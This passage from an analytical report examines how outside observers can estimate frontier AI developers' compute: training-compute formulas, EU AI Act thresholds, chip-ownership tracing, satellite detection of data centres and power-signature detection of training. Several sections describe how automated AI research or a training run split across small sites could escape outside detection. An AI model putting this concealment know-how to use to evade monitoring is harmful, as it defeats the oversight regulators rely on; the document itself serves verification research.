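They then changed the unit. Perhaps what researchers need is experiments close to the size of a frontier model, and not compute as such. The number of these that a company can run is

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute / training compute

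where x is the benefit of being able to extrapolate. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as the real thing, x is 1,000. With experiments as the unit, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing at all without extra experiments.

The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A single operation became far cheaper, and companies used far more compute per employee, as one would expect if compute could substitute for staff. A near-frontier experiment became more expensive because frontier models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Companies kept paying for these experiments instead of relying more on staff, which is consistent with the experiments being essential.

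Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. If raw compute were the correct unit, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the result, but it did. That favours the version with experiments, but this version has the worse data. They had no record of how much compute each company used for research, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI's figures for the same company and year imply that everything other than final runs took nine times as much compute as the final runs. The two ratios probably define "research" and "training" differently, but the gap suggests that outsiders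 know little about how companies divide their compute.

The finding that compute and researchers are substitutes isn't very robust either. It rests on 27 observations, and when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, σ fell to 0.89, slightly on the complements side. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, which seems to understate the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, or more cheaply by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the compute, or both. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also judge the evidence mixed. They point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments,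 and cite Kaplan's study and its 2022 correction as examples. But Kaplan's mistake also suggests that such extrapolations can be wrong.

An observer therefore can't yet assume that a company whose cluster has stopped growing is falling behind.

### Followers can skip much of the search

The argument applies only to whoever finds an idea first. Of the 17 methods that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed five. Others had paid for the experiments behind the remaining twelve and published the results. Even five may overstate DeepSeek's share, since developers tend to cite their own work. Stealing a method would save the same expense, but the method would not appear in any list of citations.

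Epoch AI infers from OpenAI's spending that if most of the money goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet a model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, scores about as well on an index of cyber capabilities as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

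Following other developers still takes compute beyond the final training run, though. Final runs are a minority of research and development compute at MiniMax and Z.ai too. These companies have to make copied methods work with their own data and chips, and they presumably also try ideas of their own. So a shortage of chips is some evidence that a developer isn't leading, but much weaker evidence that it lacks a capability others had half a year ago.

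### When AI systems do the research

People doing algorithmic research don't noticeably add to electricity use, but AI systems now do part of the work, and they run on chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, has been doubling roughly every month. As AI systems do more of the research, the inference compute they use might make it easier to detect.

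The research labour itself may take little computing. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by that figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million once they allow for uncertainty. This assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need no more compute to run than today's models.

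By the same arithmetic, a workforce equivalent to 10,000 researchers, more than any frontier company is likely to employ, would use only 0.05% of that capacity, or 0.5% at the low end of the estimate. No outside analyst could notice such a change at a company that, according to Epoch AI, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before.

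The experiments that these AI researchers run would use much more compute than the researchers themselves, at least if compute and labour are complements. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projects that the leading company will use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. A company that did this would have much more compute than its customers' use could explain. An outside analyst might spot the surplus by comparing chip numbers with estimates of customer use, but a large training run or capacity bought ahead of demand could also explain it.

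A data center looks the same from outside whatever its chips are being used for. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing. An intelligence service would need a source inside the company to detect this.

A cloud provider that rents chips to a developer is somewhat better placed. It knows which machines the developer uses and may be able to tell how much data leaves the data centre. That amount should be higher when the machines are serving customers than when research agents are mostly exchanging files with one another. The provider still might not know what the agents are working on, and a developer that uses its own data centres has no such provider.

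Only a reviewer with inside access could reliably tell the two workloads apart. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues could find no public data on the last of these.

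## What a model's training compute still says about its capability

When analysts can't see a developer's algorithms, they often rely on the compute used in its final training run instead. They estimate it from either the model's design or the hardware. The European Commission (2025) explains both methods in guidelines for companies covered by the EU's AI Act.

### Estimating the figure

The design method uses the formula

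training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. To process a token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, which makes six.

The hardware method uses

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

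where utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for an outsider to try both. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the design method gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Training took 30.84 million H100-hours, or about 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 40% utilisation, the hardware method gives

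(1.11 × 10¹¹) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The results differ by about 16%, which is within the 30% error that the European Commission allows in companies' estimates. They would agree if utilisation were 35%. Meta reported 38–43%, so the chip-hours may include work that the design method leaves out, such as restarts after faults. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ from the Austrian regulator RTR.

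Each method has an input that is easy to get wrong. In a mixture-of-experts model, N must be the number of active parameters, those that process each token, not the total. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, has 37 billion active parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* also puts its pre-training at about 3 × 10²⁴. For the hardware method, an analyst needs to know which number format the developer used, because chips have a higher peak speed at lower precision.

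For closed models, whose developers keep the weights and most technical details private, outsiders usually lack N, D, the number of chips and the length of the run. Utilisation is easier to estimate, since well-run training usually achieves 35–50%. Analysts can sometimes guess N from a model's speed. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) found that GPT-4.5 generated text about half as fast as xAI's Grok 3 and inferred that, other things being equal, GPT-4.5 had more than twice as many active parameters. The amount of training data has no such outward sign, and neither does the amount of compute used in later training stages, which matters much more for the models of 2026 than it did for Llama 3.1.

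These gaps date back at least to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI had to guess how much compute went into o1 and wasn't certain which earlier model OpenAI had built it on.

### Why the same compute can buy different capability

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, according to the Epoch AI article. More compute meant a larger model trained on more data, and such models were reliably better.

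Reasoning models weakened the relationship between training compute and capability. Developers make these models with reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training. A pre-trained model attempts many problems, and the developer scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make successful reasoning more likely.

Extra post-training made a big difference at first because developers had been using so little compute for it. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for post-training, which was the usual ratio until 2024. Tripling pre-training raises the total from 101 to 301, while tripling post-training raises it only to 103. From about September 2024, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pre-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Two models could therefore have almost the same training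 compute and differ in capability as much as if one had used three times as much compute as the other.

OpenAI's o1 scored much higher than GPT-4o after extra training that Epoch AI thinks probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH test. But o1 also reasons at length before it answers, so training doesn't account for the whole gain. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner example, because the scores come from different points in the same training run. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

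Gains may not continue to take so little compute. Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025. At tenfold every four months, the 1 unit in the example would become 100 in eight months. Tripling it again would then raise the total from 200 to 400, which a FLOP count would clearly show. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that growth at this rate probably couldn't continue for much more than a year. An analyst should therefore not assume that post-training is still a negligible part of a newer model's total compute.

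**Synthetic data**, meaning training data that another model wrote, makes it less clear what to count as training compute, so two careful analysts could publish different figures for the same model. Generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget, according to Epoch AI, which leaves this compute out of its training compute estimates. The European Commission counts it unless the data are public, and includes any samples the developer discarded.

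**Inference compute** can raise performance after training has ended. A model with 37 billion active parameters does about 74 billion operations to write a token, so 100,000 tokens of reasoning take about 7.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. DeepSeek-R1's pre-training took as much compute as about 450 million such answers. It is therefore practical for a user to run the model for a very long time on one hard problem, which leaves its training compute unchanged. Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without them, though the underlying model was the same.

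### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

For several years, each whole-number version of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, so OpenAI's version numbers roughly indicated training compute. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

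Epoch AI uses rough costs to illustrate how this could happen. It assumes that OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the newer reasoning methods, a model could reach the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The GPT-4.5 figure is an informed guess based on the cost of another company's model, and the tenfold saving in pre-training is estimated from limited data and varies between tests.

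OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and experiment compute, and perhaps enough suitable training problems. Reinforcement learning is harder to test on a large model because the model takes longer to run. Competitors were also catching up, and Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding.

An analyst who ranked the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute would have been a better guide, because the company was using more compute overall even though the final training run got smaller. That spending was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

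Like GPT-5, other leading models had modest training runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, which would come to 56-fold over the same period, but the models with the most compute were often not the best ones.

Pre-training still worked, but OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow compares eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. These models were built in much the same way, so their scores show how performance changes with compute. GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, performed about as well as that relationship predicts, or better.

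Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, because the easy gains from post-training would run out and OpenAI was adding many more chips. If so, the drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was a one-time effect of a new method. The FLOP figure still wouldn't help an analyst predict when the next such method will arrive.

### Compute thresholds in law

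The AI Act puts stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must assess and test their models for dangerous capabilities, secure them, and report serious incidents. These duties target models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have them if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP.

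Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-R1's pre-training took about a third of the threshold, and adding 20% to that for reinforcement learning brings the total to only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Yet DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which was roughly comparable to the Llama model before any reasoning training. The presumption therefore applies only to the older, weaker model of the two. *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts Kimi K2, another capable Chinese model, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, also below the threshold.

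The counting rules create further gaps. The European Commission says a company that starts from another model's weights should count the compute that went into them, but a company that distils another model need not count the compute used to train that model. Companies can also leave out the compute used for reward models (separate models that score attempts during reinforcement learning) and for exploratory research, even if that research produced the algorithms that give them their advantage.

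Compute can also make a modest model look important. The European Commission uses a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. One of its examples is a language model with only 600 million parameters, which reached 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another, with 3.8 billion parameters, reached only 7.5 × 10²² and falls below the threshold. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" in this context.

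Supporters of thresholds can accept all this and still defend them as a first filter. Epoch AI and its co-authors point out that companies decide roughly how much training compute to use before a run starts, that auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that it is comparable across companies. A threshold can pick out models that deserve a closer look without predicting exactly how capable they are. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) accepts that some high-compute models may pose little risk and that some low-compute models may pose a great deal.

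The EU's rule has a second stage, in which a provider can ask for its model to be reassessed. This makes false alarms tolerable. Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Misses are still more serious than false alarms, because someone has to notice the model before the Commission can designate it. That is easy enough when anyone can test the model, but much harder when a company hasn't released it.

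The filter also depends on honest reporting. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several civil-society groups told EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use.

### Whether the EU will change its number

The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the official text as of 27 July 2026, after the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules with fines, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission may also review the compute threshold, which an internal note listed among the year's priorities for review, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

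The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it's not obvious in which direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. But training runs are also growing, which is a reason to raise it. At fivefold a year, the largest are 25 times bigger after two years, and 10²⁵ no longer singles out the frontier. A lower threshold would suit the Act's concern with dangerous capabilities, and a higher one its concern with the most advanced models.

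In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose regular reviews and a framework for adjusting the threshold. They also suggest that companies notify regulators when they commit resources to pre-training, which would give regulators some lead time. But at that point a company might not yet know how much post-training it will do.

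A companion study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring capability directly. It combines scores from several tests into one, weighting each test based on how results vary across existing models. A regulator would then compare a new model's score with a reference model's. This would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses, but only once the model exists. The tests would also need frequent replacement. One suggested test is the hardest level of MATH, on which o1 had already scored 95%.

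Another study proposes considering a model's reach as well, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. That makes sense for harms that depend on how many people use a model, but it wouldn't help find a powerful model with few users. These are all research proposals, and the Commission hasn't committed to any of them.

### What a FLOP figure still supports

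A model's training compute gives a rough lower bound on its capability. Developers seldom lose the knowledge of how to use compute well, so a competent company that uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general-purpose language model today should at least match what Meta achieved with that amount in 2024. An inexperienced developer or a botched run could fall short. Training compute doesn't give a similar upper bound, because better post-training or more inference compute could make the model much more capable.

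Training compute is also useful for comparing models built with similar methods, such as the Llama 3 family, whose models came from one company within eight months. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 only about six months apart, but changed its methods in between. Analysts should therefore check that two models had similar post-training before drawing strong conclusions from a difference in FLOP, even if the release dates are close.

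Finally, compute helps show who can afford to compete at the frontier, but the measure to use is the compute a company has, rather than what it used in its final training run. A company that has just trained a small model may own enough chips to train a far larger one. With 200,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, it could do a run of about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, about 16 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI notes that companies kept building data centres while growth in training runs slowed, so training compute could rise again quickly.

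## What chip purchases, power use and satellite images reveal

Outside analysts can estimate how much computing power a developer has by tracking chips from seller to buyer, or by finding its data centers and working out what they contain. They usually give the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. In an example from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100.

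### From chip sales to owners

Chip makers seldom publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales estimates the number from the revenue that Nvidia and AMD report. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership then divides the total among buyers. Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, and the top four or five account for about half. Market researchers have estimated individual shares. Omdia, for example, put Microsoft's purchases in 2024 at 485,000 Nvidia AI chips and Meta's at 224,000.

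Estimates of a company's chip purchases can be checked against its capital spending, which is what it spends on buildings and equipment. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than in 2024, even though Meta was expanding mainly because of AI. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the share to about 13%. Capital spending is of little use beyond such checks, because companies don't report how much of it goes on AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and Google's includes data centres full of its own chips.

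According to *How to Catch a GPU*, which uses Epoch AI's data, analysts can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies as a group, and 3.36 million belong to smaller known firms and unknown owners. These figures must be in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holding at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

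*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that analysts could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million untraced. That is a very loose limit on the size of a hidden cluster, because a million H100s at 40% utilisation could do about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, about 80 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

Trade restrictions create another gap. To estimate what Chinese companies own, Epoch AI counts Huawei's chips and those that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export rules. The result is just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. This excludes both computing that Chinese companies rent abroad and smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist have estimated, with a wide margin of error, that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China illegally in 2024.

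An error of 100,000 chips is too small to change the balance between the two countries, which is what Epoch AI wanted to measure. But DeepSeek-V3 was trained in two months on about 2,000 chips of this class, and 100,000 would make fifty such clusters. As algorithms improve, an error that hardly affects the national total becomes large enough to account for all the chips a capable developer needs.

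You can know who owns a chip without knowing who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, and Google divides its chips among its AI researchers, cloud customers and products. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% confidence interval |
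|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Of the companies compared, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind has the widest interval because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips. That interval overlaps so much with OpenAI's that either company could have been ahead. Epoch AI is more confident about some of the others. It considers Anthropic almost certainly well behind OpenAI and ranks SpaceXAI as probably fifth.

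### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must tell investors about its major obligations. When Anthropic first published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, it redacted the total of its computing commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. In an amendment of 10 November, it disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to 30 September 2027. Anthropic expects to incur about half of the total before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

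Reuters had already seen a confidential draft with a smaller total of at least $518 billion, broken down by supplier. The list in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* includes $161.2 billion in equipment leases related to Broadcom, at least $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic must pay about 80% of the money whether or not it uses the capacity. The main exception is an agreement with xAI worth up to $84.5 billion, most of which Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice.

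These contracts are strong evidence that Anthropic plans to compete at the frontier for years, and they give observers long advance notice. They are much weaker evidence of any particular advance, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Anthropic told investors that customers consistently want more computing than it has, so it would probably have signed similar contracts even if its researchers had discovered nothing new.

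Company accounts reveal more about how existing chips are used than satellite images, which cannot show how spending is split between serving customers and research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% went on serving customers and at least 66% on training, research and internal use.

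But Anthropic runs its compute as a single shared resource and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost among purposes, so a different accounting rule could change the percentages even if the research stayed the same. The 66% also combines final training runs, experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude, which an analyst looking for algorithmic progress would most want to see separately.

Suppliers' filings may reveal some of a private company's deals. Cape Fear Advisors traced some of Anthropic's arrangements this way in the financial newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. One filing, by the data-centre company TeraWulf, records a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. But this method misses a lot. According to the newsletter, a deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appears in a press release but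 in none of CoreWeave's filings with the US securities regulator.

### From cooling equipment to chips

In November 2025, Epoch AI launched the Frontier Data Centers Hub, a public database of large AI data centres that it has since renamed AI Data Centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database describes how its researchers start with a rumour about a data centre and work out how many chips it has.

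Researchers who track data centres usually learn of a site from news, company announcements or other databases. If they know only the county, they search satellite images of it. In one case, they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, looked there for freshly cleared land, and found buildings that matched those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

In satellite images, an AI data centre differs from a warehouse in having cooling units with large fans on the roof or beside the walls, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Local permits can provide details the images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so in the US the owner normally needs an air-quality permit. The application includes the number and capacity of the generators and sometimes the plans for the whole site.

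The researchers then count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each from its type, its size and its fans. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling capacity indicates IT power, the power available to the computing equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

chips = IT power / (power per chip × equipment overhead)

H100-equivalents = chips × speed per chip / speed of an H100

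The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, and the equipment overhead for processors, memory and networking that aren't AI chips. Suppose a site has 55 cooling units of 2 megawatts each and a cooling overhead of 1.1. Its IT power is 100 megawatts. If each chip draws 1,000 watts and the equipment overhead is 1.74, the site has room for about 57,500 chips. If each chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, that makes about 144,000 H100-equivalents. (These inputs are made up, except for 1.74, which Epoch AI uses for chips not made by Nvidia.)

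Epoch AI often guesses the chip type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened, using its own data on chip ownership. For xAI, those data rely on the data-centre estimates. The sales figures and the site figures therefore aren't independent, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that means a range of roughly 70 to 140, not counting any error about the chips. Comparing several sources helps. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of total power per building ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling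 towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which it rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size.

Electricity use alone can be a misleading measure of a data center's computing capacity, which also depends on its chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a Nebraska site with three working buildings, each with about 79 megawatts of IT power. It estimates that the first building has 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third about 111,000, because Google probably filled the third with newer chips. The difference between countries can be even larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts but only 81,000 H100-equivalents.

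The Omaha images also revealed the project long before it was running. Land clearing began in November 2021, and the first building probably began operating in April 2024. At the sites covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), reaching 1 gigawatt takes between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction.

Epoch AI's data center database launched with 13 US sites that held about 15% of the world's AI compute. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate. The rest is hidden from outside analysts, though perhaps not deliberately. Much of it may be in sites below 100 megawatts, which attract less publicity. Amazon's standard buildings are also hard to identify because they can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling equipment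 outside.

Even a perfect analysis of a site may not identify its user. Epoch AI says that agreements between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret, and it marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as "speculative". *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that the country where a supercomputer is located may not be the country using it, since customers can use many of these machines remotely. Even when the user is known, the purpose may be unclear. Anthropic, for example, said in April 2026 that it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips both to train and to serve Claude.

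### How small a site can be and still stand out

The largest sites are getting easier to find. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But better algorithms reduce the size of the smallest site that matters, and smaller sites are harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* examines sites of four sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling | Prospects if nobody conceals the site |
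|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large arrays of cooling equipment | Satellite images should reveal it |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building | Satellite images mostly reveal it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Hard to tell from other buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | Nothing distinctive outside |

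The limit of about 10 megawatts comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed the only four below, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Its limit could therefore lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that the figure rests on this single analysis.

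A limit of roughly this size is to be expected, because cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings at or below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a large array of towers is unusual enough to deserve a closer look.

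A 1-megawatt AI site can use the same chillers as a supermarket or an office block. A 0.1-megawatt site needs only packaged air-conditioning units, which 43% of US commercial buildings have. Even if every AI site of that size had these units, seeing them would multiply the odds that a building is an AI site by only about 2.3 (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.43), which is little help with millions of buildings to search. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need access to the airspace, and the pictures show the same ordinary exterior.

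Electricity records have a similar weakness. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centres draw power steadily day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. The US alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines. An earlier study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for investigators to check one by one, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An analyst would also need the electricity companies to cooperate.

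Deliberate concealment makes all of these signs harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents as difficult to hide, but doesn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

Better algorithms and better chips both make frontier AI development harder to detect. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a run that needs 32,500 H100s today will need 10,000 in about thirteen months. Chips also do more computing per watt over time, so a limit fixed in megawatts allows more computing each year. At the efficiency of the third Omaha building, 10 megawatts of IT power supports about 14,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's projection for a fifth building, due in 2028, implies about 50,000 for the same power.

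### Training across several sites

These limits apply to a single site, but a developer can spread a training run across several sites. In ordinary training, many chips process different parts of the data, then combine their adjustments to the weights before the next step. Fast cables inside a data centre make this quick.

Over long distances, exchanging results between sites becomes a bottleneck. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection needs 64 seconds to transmit that much, whereas a training step may take about one second. Low-bandwidth training methods reduce the delay by letting each site work alone for many steps before the sites pool their results. Pooling every 500 steps would add about 13% to the training time. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make training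 less effective.

*How to Catch a GPU* lists low-bandwidth training among the trends that will make compute limits harder to enforce. A run on 20,000 H100s at one site would draw about 20 megawatts, which is above the threshold for satellite detection. If the run were split evenly between ten sites, each would draw about 2 megawatts and fall below that threshold.

Splitting a training run across sites joined by low-bandwidth links doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, so tracing chip sales remains just as useful. Splitting also requires more leases, staff and data connections, any of which might expose one site and lead investigators to the others. This approach therefore favours methods that follow purchases and people over methods that look for buildings.

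For the big companies, which train in the open, the size of a site no longer limits the size of a training run. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them. The buildings at a listed site might therefore be unable to train one model together, or the whole site might be only one part of a larger run.

### Recognising training from power draw

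Once an observer has found a site, its electricity use may help show what the chips there are doing. When many chips train a model together, they draw high power while calculating and less while exchanging results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Chips that answer users' questions do not share such a rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, cite two studies that measured power close to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a 10-megahertz probe around the cables that supply a graphics processor, and distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari used telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself, such as power and memory use. With one reading a second, they identified training with 98.2% accuracy. But an inspector who relies on telemetry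 has to trust hardware that the operator controls.

A meter on a whole building's power supply would be easier to install and to protect from tampering than the probe, but it would be about a million times slower and would record only the building's total power use. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues modelled whether such a meter could still detect the rhythm of training. That rhythm drifts, for instance when an overheating chip slows down all the others, so they used a sonar technique for tracking a signal whose frequency changes.

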